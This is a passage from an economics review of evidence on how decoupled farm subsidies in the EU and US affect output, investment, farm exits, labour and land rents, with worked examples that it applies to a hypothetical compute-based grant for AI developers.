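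Investment followed the same pattern. A higher intervention price increased farm investment significantly, mainly because it made prices less volatile, while a higher SPS had a much smaller effect. In an earlier conference paper, *Modelling the Impact of the CAP Reform on Farm Investments*, Sckokai and Moro (2005) found that moving support from prices to direct payments tended to reduce investment.

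The Irish figures compare the decoupled payment with the old coupled payments, whereas Sckokai and Moro's Italian figures compare it with price support, which affects output more. If the area payments are the benchmark in Italy too, the degree of decoupling for cereals becomes 0.07/0.5, or about 0.14, which is still only a fifth of the Irish figure for grain.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the methods. The Irish calculation treats anything that kept farmers planting and that the model missed as an effect of the payment, so it may overstate that effect. The Italian method may understate it, because it counts only the effects that Sckokai and Moro built into their model, mainly those of risk and of investment over time. For example, it could not capture the effect of the duty to keep land in good condition, which came with a payment introduced after the period the data cover.

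No farm in the Italian data had ever received the SPS, so Sckokai and Moro had to assume that farmers would respond to wealth and risk under it as they had under the old system. In a 2005 study of five countries, Sckokai and the economist Jesús Antón had concluded that such data could not be used to estimate how decoupled the SPS was, because the scheme itself might change farmers' behaviour. The simulated rise in support was also small, equivalent to raising the price farmers expected by slightly more than 1%. The results therefore show the effect of making an existing payment a little larger, not how many farms would close if the whole payment disappeared.

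Boulanger and colleagues also describe a study of Finnish grain farms by Koundouri and others, which used data from 1992 to 2003. In its simulations, area payments and the SPS both slightly reduced total output. The area payments had twice the effect, but they were also worth twice as much, so the effect per euro was about the same.

### Comparing countries that decoupled to different degrees

Some governments kept part of their payments coupled, so economists can compare farms in those countries with farms in countries that fully decoupled. Renwick and colleagues cite an analysis of EU farm accounts by Thomson and others (2009), which found few differences in production trends between the two groups, except in beef. France kept as much support coupled as the rules allowed, and its beef trends were diverging from those in the United Kingdom and Germany, which had fully decoupled.

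This pattern is to be expected from the rules. Governments could keep all of the suckler cow premium coupled but only a small part of the cereal payments, so cereal farmers in different countries faced similar incentives and beef farmers did not. The lack of a difference in cereals therefore does not show that farmers ignored decoupling. It is also weak evidence of how much the payments distorted output, because farms on both sides of the comparison received large payments.

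Renwick and colleagues judged the data too recent for a detailed statistical analysis, so they used CAPRI, a simulation model of EU farm markets. They compared a scenario in which the 2003 reform continued up to 2013 with one in which every country fully decoupled its payments. In the simulation, full decoupling reduced the number of suckler cows in the EU by about 5%, with falls of 9% in France, 13% in Spain and 25% in Portugal. Soft wheat output hardly changed. Beef output fell by only 1%, partly because beef prices rose by 5% and farmers in countries that had already decoupled, including Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, expanded their herds.

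The simulation suggests that coupled payments in one country reduced output in others. Renwick and colleagues estimated that Scottish farmers would have earned £31.6 million more if every country had fully decoupled, even though Scotland would have lost its coupled payment for beef calves. These are estimates of D − C. Renwick and colleagues did not estimate how much decoupled payments raise output, because CAPRI assumes that the effect is small.

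### Investment and farm closures

Many economists expected decoupling to speed up farm closures, because farmers who were losing money could now sell their animals and machinery and keep the payment. Kazukauskas, Newman and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The effect of decoupled direct payments on farm exit behaviour*, using records of individual farms in the 15 older member countries from 2001 to 2005. They used quasi-experimental methods, comparing farms affected by the policy change with similar farms that were unaffected or less affected. Contrary to their expectations, the reform made farms less likely to close, particularly where governments had only partly decoupled the payments. But it made leaving easier for farmers who had already decided to go.

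Kazukauskas, Newman and colleagues (2013) used two more years of data in *Disinvestment, Farm Size, and Gradual Farm Exit*. They found that the reform made most farms less likely to disinvest, meaning to run down their buildings, machinery or other capital. Livestock farms were an exception because the reform made it easier for them to close.

Taken at face value, these results mean that for most farms decoupled payments kept capital in farming at least as well as coupled payments had. But the two sets of data end in 2005 and 2007, when decoupled payments were still new and many farmers may have been waiting to see how the system worked. *A micro level analysis of the Irish agri-food sector* (2015), from Teagasc, Ireland's farm research body, describes a "safety first" approach among farmers in Ireland, Denmark and the Netherlands, where farm numbers and sizes kept changing at their historical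 pace.

The link to land may be another reason. *Impact of decoupling and modulation in the European Union* (Brady, Ekman and Rabinowicz, 2010) summarises a large EU research project that simulated individual farms competing for land in several regions. In the simulations, decoupling slowed the shift to fewer, larger farms, because farmers could earn the payment just by keeping land in good condition. When the researchers removed that duty, many more farmers left and the remaining farms grew much larger, while some land in the poorest regions fell out of use. If this is right, the payment slowed closures mainly because farmers had to keep their land to claim it, a requirement that the hypothetical AI grant does not have.

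The same project surveyed farmers in 2005 about their plans for the next five years under the old policy and under the new one. Few farmers in England or France planned to change their decisions about leaving farming or expanding because of the reform. Some Swedish farmers planned to leave earlier, and some intended to keep land in good condition without producing anything on it. Surveys of intentions have limits because farmers may expect the policy to change again or may answer in the hope of influencing it.

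Later surveys gave similar results. Bartolini (2011), in *Farm investment behaviour under the CAP reform process*, used a 2009 survey and found that decoupling had changed nothing for about half of the farms. In Irish dairy farming, Boulanger and colleagues report that 11% of surveyed farmers planned to leave within five years, while a model that assumed full decoupling projected that 32% would leave within ten. The gap is too wide for the different time periods alone to explain.

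*The empirics of decoupling* (Esposti, 2017) used a dose–response function to estimate how changes in production and investment on Italian farms related to the amount of support each farm received. Farms' responses varied with the level of support, and the reform affected their choice of products differently from their investment, in some respects in opposite directions. Measuring only one could therefore give a misleading picture of how farms responded. Esposti followed the same farms throughout, so the results leave out farms that closed, where decoupling may have had some of its largest effects on output.

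### Productivity is a different question

Many of the studies that use data from after 2005 measure productivity, usually as total factor productivity. This is the part of a farm's output that its land, labour, capital and materials do not account for. In terms of growth,

growth in output = growth in productivity + growth in inputs (weighted by their importance).

A study of productivity measures only the first term on the right-hand side, while the output distortion depends on both.

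Suppose a farm has 70 hectares of good land that yield 8 tonnes each and 30 hectares of poor land that yield 4 tonnes each. It harvests 680 tonnes, or 6.8 tonnes per hectare. After decoupling, the farmer stops sowing the poor land. Output falls by 18% to 560 tonnes, while the yield per sown hectare rises by 18% to 8 tonnes. A second farmer with the same land uses the payment to rent and sow another 20 hectares of the same average quality. Output rises by 20% and productivity does not change. Someone who looked only at productivity would notice the first farmer's response but miss the second's, even though the payment increased production only on the second farm.

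In *Impact of CAP subsidies on productivity*, on the website CAP Reform, the Irish economist Alan Matthews recounts an online exchange about productivity with a dairy farmer, Martin Crowe. Matthews had argued that farmers who receive 70% of their income as a cheque in the post have less reason to innovate to increase the other 30%. Crowe replied that the 70% gave farmers the security and confidence to try.

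Matthews then turned to *CAP subsidies and the productivity of EU farms* (Rizov, Pokrivcak and Ciaian, 2013), which used farm accounts from the 15 older member countries from 1990 to 2008. Before decoupling, doubling subsidies cut productivity by between zero and 3.7%, depending on the country. After decoupling, larger subsidies went with higher productivity in ten of the 15 countries, but the relationship was statistically significant in only six. Matthews concluded that Crowe's view fitted the evidence better, but that the effect was small. Matthews also noted that the study does not address whether decoupled subsidies raise output by encouraging investment or the use of more inputs.

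Other studies of the switch also found gains. *The impact of decoupled subsidies on productivity in agriculture* (Kazukauskas, Newman and Sauer, 2014) found some evidence that decoupling increased productivity on Irish, Danish and Dutch farms. *Revisiting the impact of decoupled subsidies on farm performance* (Mennig and Sauer, 2024) found a significant productivity gain on French and British farms, which also diversified their businesses. The study compared similar arable farms in the two countries from 2003 to 2008, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Decoupled direct payments make agriculture more productive* (2023). The United Kingdom fully decoupled its payments in 2005, while France started a year later and kept the maximum coupled share until 2010.

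The two countries' policies differed greatly in 2005 but only modestly afterwards, because French arable farmers received most of their support in decoupled form from 2006. Other events that affected the two countries differently in those years, such as changes in exchange rates, could also have influenced the result. Mennig and Sauer grouped farms by production method before comparing them, which reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in farm type for an effect of policy.

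Biagini, Antonioli and Severini (2022), in *The impact of CAP subsidies on the productivity of cereal farms*, found less favourable results in farm accounts for 2008 to 2018. In France, farms with larger decoupled payments were clearly less productive. There was weak evidence of a negative effect in Germany and the United Kingdom and of a positive effect in Spain, and no significant effect in Italy or Poland. They concluded that subsidies in general did the most harm to the least productive farms and may have delayed their closure without preventing it.

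These results are compatible with those of Mennig and Sauer, who estimated the effect of ending the link between payments and production. Biagini and colleagues estimated the effect of a larger payment once that link had gone. Farms may become more productive when they no longer have to grow a particular crop to receive support, yet gain no productivity, or lose a little, from each extra euro of unconditional money. The second result is more relevant to a government considering a new grant, but neither study measures a grant's effect on output.

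### How much simulations depend on the assumed coupling

Since few studies measure the output distortion directly, governments often rely on simulations, and in these the economist has to choose how strongly farmers respond to decoupled payments. Boulanger and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They ran the same model of the world economy, called MAGNET, three times with different assumptions about which inputs the payment subsidises:

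- In the first run, the whole payment goes to land. Farmland is nearly fixed in supply, so the subsidy mostly raises rents and hardly affects output. This is equivalent to assuming that the payment is decoupled.
- In the second run, between 4% and 18% of the payment goes to land, a range based on studies of rents, and the model spreads the rest over land, labour and capital.
- In the third run, the model spreads the whole payment over land, labour and capital in proportion to their use.

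When part of the payment subsidises labour and capital, a cut in the payment makes workers and investment leave farming, so output falls. The table shows the modelled effect on output of lower decoupled payments between 2013 and 2020.

| | All to land | Small share to land, rest spread | All spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, EU | −0.1% | −2.3% | −2.5% |
| Wheat, France | −0.1% | −2.6% | −2.7% |
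| Wheat, Ireland | +0.1% | −12.8% | −13.3% |
| Cattle and sheep, Ireland | 0.0% | −10.9% | −11.4% |

The same cut in payments therefore leaves Irish wheat production unchanged or reduces it by about 13%, depending on how strongly payments are assumed to be coupled to production. Ireland's result is extreme because the cut equalled 12% of the value of the land, labour and capital in Irish farming, the highest share of any region in the model. By contrast, total EU farm output in 2020 is almost identical in all three runs, because the runs with more coupling produce larger gains when payments rise before 2013 and larger losses when they fall afterwards.

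Boulanger and colleagues preferred the second approach, but they based only the land share on evidence. They spread the rest of the payment evenly because its actual effect was "still unknown". Balkhausen and others reviewed earlier simulations of the 2003 reform and found that the assumed degree of decoupling influenced the results more than anything else. Boysen and others tried to replace the assumption with data by setting the degree so that their model matched trends in Irish output after 2005. This is an improvement, but those trends also reflect the high cereal prices of 2007 and 2008.

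A simulation in which decoupled payments cause negligible distortion is therefore weak evidence that the real distortion is negligible. The same would be true of a model of AI developers built on the assumption that a grant simply goes to shareholders.

### Farms that received a payment for the first time

The closest European evidence on D − N comes from countries that joined the EU in 2004, where farmers had previously received much less support. Brady and colleagues report interviews with 220 farmers in Lithuania and 154 in Slovakia about their plans under the old national policy and under the new EU payments. With the EU payments, Lithuanian farmers were more willing to run larger farms, and significantly more Slovak farmers wanted to stay in agriculture.

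Both answers suggest that the payments would raise output. But SAPS, the flat-rate scheme in these countries, paid more to farmers who took on more eligible land, so the wish to expand is partly a response to a subsidy on land. The wish to stay is more relevant to a fixed grant, although these farmers also had to keep their land to be paid. The figures also measure farmers' plans rather than their harvests.

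In 1996, the US Congress introduced fixed payments based on past production. Some farms did not take part, so researchers could compare farms with and without the payment. Howley and colleagues describe mixed results: a 2003 study for the US Department of Agriculture found no effect on production, while several others found modest effects. Key, Lubowski and Roberts (2005) found that participating farms increased their crop plantings by 38% to 59% more than non-participating farms.

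The 38% to 59% would be a very large distortion if the fixed payments had caused it, but it is better evidence about the 1996 law as a whole than about those payments. The law also ended the requirement that participating farms leave some land idle, so these farms had more room to expand than others. Farmers who joined the programme may also have differed from those who stayed out.

England's delinked payments could provide a better test, because they required neither land nor production. When the government cut them, some farms lost much more than others, so economists could compare the later output of similar farms that lost large and small amounts. They would have to account for the environmental schemes, which pay some of the same farms to use their land differently.

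## Why can a fixed payment still raise farm output?

A fixed payment can change how much farmers grow even though it does not make another tonne of wheat more profitable. This can happen if farmers dislike risk, cannot borrow as much as they would like, or farm partly because they enjoy it. Expectations about future payments also matter, but they depend on whether the government keeps the reference period fixed, whereas risk, credit, labour and land could affect output even if it never changed.

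### Risk

A farmer who dislikes risk sows less land than would maximize average profit. In *The Production Effects of Agricultural Income Support Policies under Uncertainty* (1998), the economist David Hennessy split the effect of farm support on such a farmer's production into the usual coupling effect, the wealth effect of a higher income and the insurance effect of a steadier income.

Suppose a farmer has 150 hectares, and each hectare sown earns €600 in a good year and loses €400 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely. The average gain is €100 per hectare, so a farmer who did not mind risk would sow everything. This farmer has €240,000 of wealth and values it on a logarithmic scale, which means that losing a tenth of it is equally painful at any level of wealth. The best area x maximises

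½ ln(240,000 + 600x) + ½ ln(240,000 − 400x),

which gives x = 100. The government then considers two payments, neither of which depends on the area sown.

| | Paid in a good year | Paid in a bad year | Hectares sown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed payment | €12,000 | €12,000 | 105 |
| Payment in bad years only | 0 | €24,000 | 130 |

Both payments cost €12,000 a year on average. The fixed payment adds 5 hectares through the wealth effect alone. The payment in bad years adds 30 hectares, 5 from the higher average income and 25 from insurance. If bad years are years of low prices, that payment would fail the WTO's condition (c), because the amount depends on prices after the base period.

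Hennessy simulated an Iowa maize farm under a programme that paid out when the price fell below a target. Bhaskar and Beghin report that greater support raised the farm's use of nitrogen fertiliser by up to 15% and its output by up to 2.75%, and that the insurance effect was much larger than the wealth effect. Hennessy advised governments to make sure that decoupled payments do not vary with the source of the uncertainty, a condition that a sum fixed in advance meets.

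The best-known European estimates come from Italy. In *Modelling the CAP Arable Crop Regime under Uncertainty*, Sckokai and Moro (2002) used 7,805 yearly records of larger arable farms from 1993 to 1999 to estimate how crop areas and output responded to expected prices, price variability, payments and the farm's wealth. They put relative risk aversion, a measure of caution, at 2.7. The farmer in the example has a value of 1, so the Italian farmers were considerably more cautious.

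Sckokai and Moro (2006), in *Modeling the Reforms of the Common Agricultural Policy for Arable Crops*, then simulated a larger reform that cut intervention prices by 15%, ended cereal area payments and introduced a decoupled payment. According to Boulanger and colleagues, the wealth effect on crop areas ranged from 0.1% to 1.2% and the insurance effect from 0.9% to 7.7%.

The larger range is of little use for estimating the effect of a fixed payment. In their conference paper, Sckokai and Moro explain that the EU's payments did not vary with prices, so they could measure an insurance effect only if they also changed the price floor. When they simulated a 5% cut in the floor with partial compensation, maize output fell mainly because the lower floor made prices more volatile. For a fixed payment introduced on its own, the relevant figure is the wealth effect of 0.1% to 1.2%.

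The wealth effect was small even though the 2006 simulation credited each farm with the discounted value of all its payments from 2005 to 2015. Counting several years of payments at once can have a large effect when a farmer has few other assets. If the farmer in the example received €120,000 immediately instead of €12,000, the best area would be all 150 hectares. The Italian estimates are much lower because the farms' assets were large compared with their payments, and because crop rotations, soil and equipment also limit what a farmer sows.

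These estimates are limited because the data precede decoupling, and the model applies the same degree of relative risk aversion to every farm and covers uncertain prices but not uncertain harvests. Koundouri and others estimated attitudes to harvest risk in Finland, where farmers became much less cautious after the country joined the EU in 1995. The payments led farmers to use a riskier mix of inputs, which explains why output fell slightly in that study's simulations. Greater tolerance of risk does not always raise production, because farmers may use some inputs, such as irrigation, mainly to protect against a bad year, and a richer farmer might use less of them.

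American evidence also suggests a small effect. Bhaskar and Beghin describe a study of Kansas farms by Serra and others, in which a 10% increase in decoupled payments raised output by 0.06%. Goodwin and Mishra (2006) found that larger fixed payments were associated with slightly more land under maize and soybeans. If risk were the reason, the payments should have had a larger effect on planting by cautious farmers, whom Goodwin and Mishra identified by their insurance spending. They found no significant difference, so the extra planting may have had another cause.

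### Credit

If a farmer cannot borrow enough for a worthwhile investment, a fixed payment supplies some of the cash and also makes the farmer a safer borrower. Suppose a bank lends only as much as a farm could keep repaying on a bad year's income. At 5% interest over ten years, a payment of €10,000 a year would let the farm borrow about €77,000 more, provided the bank believes the payment will continue.

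The main evidence from after decoupling is Irish. O'Toole and Thia Hennessy (2015), in *Do decoupled payments affect investment financing constraints?*, examined how closely farms' investment followed their cash flow from 2005 to 2010. If a farm can borrow, its investment should depend on how profitable the investment looks, not on how much cash the farm has that year, so a close link to cash flow suggests that the farm is short of credit. The link was weaker on farms where the decoupled payment made up more of net income, so they concluded that the payment had eased credit constraints. The effect was larger on dairy farms and younger farms, which were the most constrained.

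The test is indirect. Farmers may also take a good year as a sign that future years will be good, in which case investment would follow cash flow even if every farm could borrow. The measure of protection is the ratio of the payment to farm income, so it rises when income falls even if the payment stays the same. The period was also unusual. *Financing Constraints and Agricultural Investment* (O'Toole, Newman and Hennessy, 2014) found that financing constraints on Irish farms became much more acute after the financial crisis. The payment may have mattered more in those years than it would when banks are lending normally.

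Latruffe and others (2010) combined Lithuanian farm accounts from 2000 to 2002 with a survey that asked farmers whether they intended to expand over the next five years under the old national policy and under EU payments with national top-ups. Farmers who had been short of credit planned to grow much more under the EU payments. Boulanger and colleagues put the difference in investment between the two policies at 88% to 122%. That is a very large response, but it measures intentions, and Lithuania's flat payment per hectare, rather than easier credit, may explain some of the planned expansion.

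The American study by Goodwin and Mishra also gives a reason for caution. They used farms' debt-to-asset ratios to identify those likely to be short of credit, and found that this shortage did not affect how much land farmers planted. The European results mainly concern investment, though, which affects output later than planting does. Neither O'Toole and Hennessy nor Latruffe and others estimated how many tonnes of output the extra investment added.

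### Labour

In theory, a payment can also raise or lower farm output by changing how farmers divide their time. A farmer who receives €10,000 a year without working for it may decide to work less. If the farm is their only job, output then falls. If they also have a job elsewhere, they may cut their hours there and leave farm output unchanged. Farmers who prefer farming to their other job may even cut back on that job to farm more, as Key and Roberts (2009) argue for the United States.

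Replacing coupled payments with decoupled ones can also encourage farmers to work off the farm. Suppose a farmer earns €8 an hour from selling beef cattle and another €6 an hour from payments made per animal, while a nearby factory pays €12 an hour. Before decoupling, the farmer earns €14 an hour from the cattle and stays with them. Afterwards, an hour with the cattle earns only €8, so the farmer has a reason to take the factory job, and still collects the fixed payment.

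Hennessy and Rehman (2008) found this pattern in Ireland. Using data from 2002, they projected that decoupling would make off-farm work more likely in 84% of cases and raise the time spent on it from 1,481 to 1,760 hours (19%). Farmers would keep fewer animals but the same area of land. Boulanger and colleagues report that the loss of the coupled payments outweighed the wealth effect, which alone would have reduced off-farm work.

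In eastern Germany, where large farms employ many hired workers, Petrick and Zier (2011, 2012) estimated that the move to decoupled payments reduced farm employment by 7% in the short run and 35% in the long run. Their data end in 2006, only two years after German farms began to receive the new payment, so the long-run figure is a projection. It depends on how quickly they assumed farms adjust. If four-fifths of each year's change in employment carries over into the next year, for example, an initial fall of 7% eventually becomes 35%.

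In France, Dupraz and Latruffe (2015) found that the decoupled payment reduced the demand for family labour on crop farms. In Sweden, by contrast, Nordin (2014) estimated that support for grassland created one job per €27,500 because the money kept small farms in business.

The German and Irish figures measure the effect of the whole reform, including the loss of payments for animals and crops. A new fixed grant would have only a wealth effect on a farm that had never received coupled payments. Nordin's result is closer to that case, but Swedish farmers had to keep their grassland in good condition to receive the money, and that upkeep takes work.

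### Farming at a loss

Some farmers use the payment to keep producing at a loss. *How decoupled are decoupled payments?* (2005), by Thia Hennessy and Fiona Thorne, reports a survey of Irish farmers from the year decoupling began. A significant number planned to spend the payment on continuing or expanding production that was not viable.

Howley, Breen and colleagues, in *Does the single farm payment affect farmers' behaviour?*, later checked what farmers did. They calculated each farm's market margin by adding its sales and any remaining coupled payments, then subtracting direct costs and a share of overheads. The margin excludes the decoupled payment and deducts nothing for the farmer's own labour. The table shows how much Irish production came from farms with a positive margin.

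| Share of production on farms with a positive market margin | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suckler cows | 29% | 26% | 27% | 21% | 24% |
| Grain area | 54% | 88% | 26% | 15% | 70% |

Grain margins moved with prices, but most suckler cows were on loss-making farms every year. However, 87% to 92% of the cows were on farms with a positive income once all the family's farm income, including the decoupled payment, was counted. The national herd shrank by only 7% from 2005 to 2009. Howley and colleagues thought farmers would have cut production much further if they had treated the payment as truly decoupled.

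If a farm loses money on its cattle, that does not prove the payment is why it keeps them. Suppose a farm sells cattle for €30,000, spends €24,000 on feed and other direct costs, and has €10,000 of overheads that it cannot quickly cut. It loses €4,000 with cattle and would lose €10,000 without them, so it would keep them for a few years even if it received no payment. Howley and colleagues acknowledge that such sunk costs can make it sensible for some unprofitable farms to continue.

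Farmers were also using other income to cover losses before decoupling. In 2004, the fifth of cattle farms with the weakest margins lost an average of €25 per hectare even after subsidies, and 58% of these farmers had a job off the farm. Howley and colleagues suggest that many people value the farming life itself and will give up income to keep it. For them, the payment and a wage both help keep the farm going, so without the payment they might rely more on the wage. As a rough guide to how many would leave instead, the Kansas study by Serra and others projected that 6% of farmers would quit if the government ended their fixed payments.

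### Land

An EU farmer needs eligible land to claim the payment, so landowners may be able to charge more for that land. Economists call it capitalisation when a subsidy raises the price of a scarce input. Whether this happens depends on whether land or payment entitlements are scarcer.

Suppose a region has 100 eligible hectares that rent for €200 each, and each entitlement is worth €300 a year. If farmers hold only 90 entitlements, ten hectares cannot be used to claim the payment. A landowner who asks for more than €200 will lose the tenant to a neighbour with spare land, so the rent stays the same and farmers keep the €300. If farmers hold 110, ten entitlements have no matching land. Their holders will offer up to €300 more per hectare, and rents rise until landowners receive the whole payment.

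When entitlements differ in value, the least valuable ones limit how far rents rise. If the 20 least valuable of the 110 are worth €50 each, bidding stops once rents have risen by €50, and a farmer with a €300 entitlement keeps €250 of it. Boulanger and colleagues therefore expect capitalisation to be lowest under the historical model, in which entitlement values vary most, and highest under the regional model. Restrictions on trading entitlements also increase capitalisation, while the cost of cross-compliance reduces what a farmer will pay for land.

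Capitalisation weakens the other channels, because money that a tenant hands to a landowner does not make the tenant richer or safer to lend to. Farmers who own their land do gain, since higher land values give them more to offer a bank as security. Ciaian and Swinnen (2009) modelled French farms that were short of credit and found that area payments could raise rents by more than the payments themselves. In the model, the money made the land more productive, so farmers competed for more of it, and landowners gained between 114% and 229% of the subsidy.

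The measured share of payments that passes into rents is mostly much lower. Michalek and others (2014) compared similar farms that received different payments in the 15 older member countries and found that 6% to 7% of the payment passed into rents on average, ranging from 4% in Greece to 18% in Portugal. In the newer member states, Ciaian and Kancs (2012) found an average of 10%, with 18% in Slovakia, where large companies rent most of the land, and 5% in Poland, where families own most of theirs. Kilian and others (2012) found far higher rates in Bavaria, where each additional euro of direct payments raised rents by 28 to 78 cents, and contracts signed after 2005 passed on a further 16 to 20 cents.

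O'Neill and Hanrahan, in *The Capitalization of Coupled and Decoupled CAP Payments into Land Rental Rates*, published a later study that helps to explain the gap. They followed 2,082 Irish farms from 2000 to 2009 and allowed rents to adjust slowly. In simplified form, their equation is

rent this year = γ × rent last year + ω × payment + other terms.

An extra euro of payment raises the rent by ω in the first year. A share γ of each year's rise carries over into the next, so the total rise approaches ω/(1 − γ). For crop farms after decoupling, ω was 0.25 and γ was about 0.53, so an extra euro raised the rent by 25 cents in the first year and by about 53 cents in the long run.

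| Long-run rise in rent per extra euro of payment | Before decoupling | After decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Crop farms | 90 cents | 53 cents |
| Dairy farms | 77 cents | 41 cents |
| Sheep farms | 67 cents | 35 cents (not significant) |
| Cattle farms | 54 cents (not significant) | 21 cents |

Capitalisation roughly halved, although the estimates are imprecise and only the change for crop farms exceeds the margin of error. O'Neill and Hanrahan attribute the fall to a rule that let Irish farmers consolidate their entitlements when a lease ended. A farmer who had 60 entitlements worth €300 each and lost 20 rented hectares could exchange all 60 for 40 worth €450 each. The farmer kept the full €18,000 without renting replacement land. Consolidation also reduced the number of entitlements relative to the land available, which should lower rents.

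In Bavaria the change went the other way, because decoupling tied much of the old livestock money to hectares, which gave landowners more subsidy to capture.

Differences between countries cannot account for the whole gap, because Michalek and others estimated only 5% for Germany and 6% for Ireland. Timing explains some of the gap. O'Neill and Hanrahan estimated 7 to 25 cents for the first year after decoupling, which is much closer to 6% than their long-run estimates are. Michalek and others had only a few years of data, and leases in most of Europe last longer than the 11 months usual in Ireland, so many of the rents they studied had not yet adjusted.

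The studies also differ in whether they measure an average rate, which is the whole rise in rents divided by the whole payment, or a marginal rate, which is the rise caused by one more euro of payment. In the newer member states the average rate was 10% and the marginal rate 19%. In the older ones, however, the average rate fell as payments grew, so the marginal rate must have been below the average. The distinction therefore cannot explain why the Bavarian figures are higher. They may be higher because better land earned both higher rents and higher payments, and a study that does not fully adjust for land quality would attribute some of the difference in rents to the payment. A study of Italian crop farms from 1994 to 2008 found no significant effect of either coupled or decoupled payments on rents, which adds to the doubt.

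Sale prices respond more strongly. Feichtinger and Salhofer (2015) estimated that cutting the decoupled payment by €50 per hectare in 2007 would have lowered the price of Bavarian farmland by €723 to €1,397 per hectare. A permanent payment of €50 a year is worth €1,000 at 5% interest. At that rate, buyers were paying for roughly the whole subsidy and expected it to last.

### Which channels have the best evidence?

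The evidence is strongest for the land channel. Several studies use real rents or prices from after 2005, and nearly all find that landowners receive part of the payment, though their estimates of the share vary widely. But this channel does the least to raise output, because the money goes to landowners who may not farm.

Boulanger and colleagues treat the rest of the payment as coupled to production through the other channels, but farmers can also save the money or spend it on their families.

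The evidence for the credit effect is the next strongest. The Irish study uses farm records from after decoupling, and the European studies consistently find that payments ease borrowing, but none of them shows how much output increases as a result. The evidence for the wealth effect ranks third. The theory is well developed and most estimates of the effect are small, but the European figures come from simulations with data from before 2005.

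The evidence that payments sustain loss-making farms is weaker still. Irish accounts show that many farms lose money on what they sell, but nobody knows how many would have stopped without the payment. The evidence on labour is the weakest, because the studies disagree even on the direction of the effect, and most of them measure the end of coupled payments and the start of the fixed one together.

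## Can eligibility based on the past stay in the past?

A closed reference period keeps a grant neutral only if recipients believe it will stay closed. A company that expects the government to update the records has a reason to build a better record now.

### What a possible new base is worth

Suppose a government pays AI developers 5 cents a year for five years for every dollar they spent on compute in a reference period that has ended. Each of those dollars brings in 25 cents in total, and new spending doesn't add to the grant. But if a company sees a 30% chance that the government will move the reference period to the current year and pay on the same terms for another five years, a dollar spent now earns an expected 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 cents, before any discount for the wait. The company will plan as if a dollar of compute cost 92.5 cents.

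For the producer in the first worked example, this lowers the cost of a unit from 10 to 9.25, so output rises from 100 units to about 117. A tax credit of 7.5% would have the same effect.

| Perceived chance that the base will move | Expected return per dollar spent now | Units produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 2.5 cents | 105 |
| 30% | 7.5 cents | 117 |
| 60% | 15 cents | 138 |

The distortion depends on what the company believes, so it arises even if the government never moves the base. In that case the company will have produced the 17 extra units for money it never receives.

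At a discount rate of 10%, with the first payment a year after the spending, the expected return on a dollar falls from 7.5 cents to 5.7. If the new base were a three-year average, a dollar spent in one of those years would raise the average by a third of a dollar and earn an expected 2.5 cents before discounting, but companies would have this incentive in all three years. A fixed pool of money also weakens the incentive. If the pool is $1 billion a year and all eligible spending comes to $20 billion, the rate is 5 cents per dollar. A company responsible for 30% of the spending gains 3.5 cents a year from an extra dollar, because that dollar also lowers the rate on the rest of its spending.

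The economist Daniel Sumner (2003) analysed the same problem for American crops. As Bhaskar and Beghin describe it, Sumner's "degree of linkage" between current production and future payments depends on the chance that the programme survives, the chance of an update and the effect of the new base on payments. In simplified form,

linkage = chance of renewal × chance of an update if renewed × discounted payment per unit of new base.

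The 30% chance in the example could be the product of a 60% chance that the government renews the grant and a 50% chance that a renewed grant uses newer records. If the company became 90% sure of renewal and kept its 50% estimate for newer records, the expected return would rise to 11.25 cents. A government can therefore strengthen the incentive just by making the grant look permanent.

### The American update of 2002

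The 2002 US farm law continued the fixed payments of 1996 as "direct payments", added "counter-cyclical" payments that rise when prices are low, and let farmers update the base acres that determined how much they received. Farmers who had planted more of the supported crops since 1996 could benefit, so all farmers had good reason to expect that Congress might allow another update in the next farm law, due in 2007.

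Bhaskar and Beghin modelled how a maize farmer would respond to that possibility. The farmer chooses how much to plant from 2002 to 2006, facing uncertain prices and yields, and believes that the chance of an update in 2007 is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The farmer is indifferent to risk, so the model leaves out the wealth and insurance effects. The best area to plant never fell as the perceived chance of an update rose. The possibility of an update increased planting by about 3% on average across the beliefs and prices they considered, and by 6% at most.

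McIntosh, Shogren and Dohlman (2006) tested the same idea in a laboratory. Participants divided tokens, which stood for base acres, between a supported crop and an unsupported one. When only prices were uncertain, participants who received counter-cyclical payments put 5.43% more of the acres into the supported crop than in a version without payments. When future policy was also uncertain, including a possible base update, the shift grew to 7.92%. The possibility of a new base therefore accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, which is close to the average in the model. The other 5.43% comes from payments that vary with prices, so a fixed grant would not cause it.

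Neither study measures what farmers planted after 2002. Makki, Johnson and Somwaru (2005) simulated a Minnesota farm and also found that updating could strengthen the incentive to plant crops with high counter-cyclical rates. This too is a projection, so the size of the actual response is still uncertain.

### What farmers said they expected

Coble, Miller and Hudson (2007) asked farmers in Iowa and Mississippi about future farm laws. On average, the farmers saw a 40% chance that the government would let them update their base or yields, but only 17% said they would change their planting or use of inputs because of that possibility. On average, they would accept a one-off payment of $48.16 per acre to give up the chance to update, and those who thought an update more likely asked for more.

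The 17% figure need not mean that farmers ignored the incentive. Some may already have been planting all their suitable land, and others may have thought the gain too small to justify breaking a crop rotation. If the 17% raised their area by the 3% in Bhaskar and Beghin's model and the other farmers kept theirs the same, the total area would rise by only about 0.5%. This is a rough estimate because it combines two separate studies.

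As in the European surveys, some answers may be strategic. Respondents who want an update have a reason to overstate its value, and those who plan to plant to gain a larger base may prefer not to say so. The Irish evidence on loss-making farms gives some reason to trust the direction of stated plans, but not their size, which is needed to estimate the distortion.

European research on expectations predates the EU's own change of base. Boulanger and colleagues list eight studies on the subject, none using data from after 2009.

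Two of the studies Bhaskar and Beghin review suggest that farmers adjust before a reform arrives. Lagerkvist and Olson (2002) found that Minnesota farms changed their ratio of debt to assets in anticipation of lower support. Lagerkvist (2005) used a survey of Swedish farmers to calculate the return they would require before buying farmland ahead of the EU's 2003 reform. Not knowing when the reform would come lowered that return, which made buying land more attractive. Uncertainty about a scheme's future can therefore encourage investment, even if nobody is sure that the investment will count towards future payments.

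### How the EU moved away from its old records

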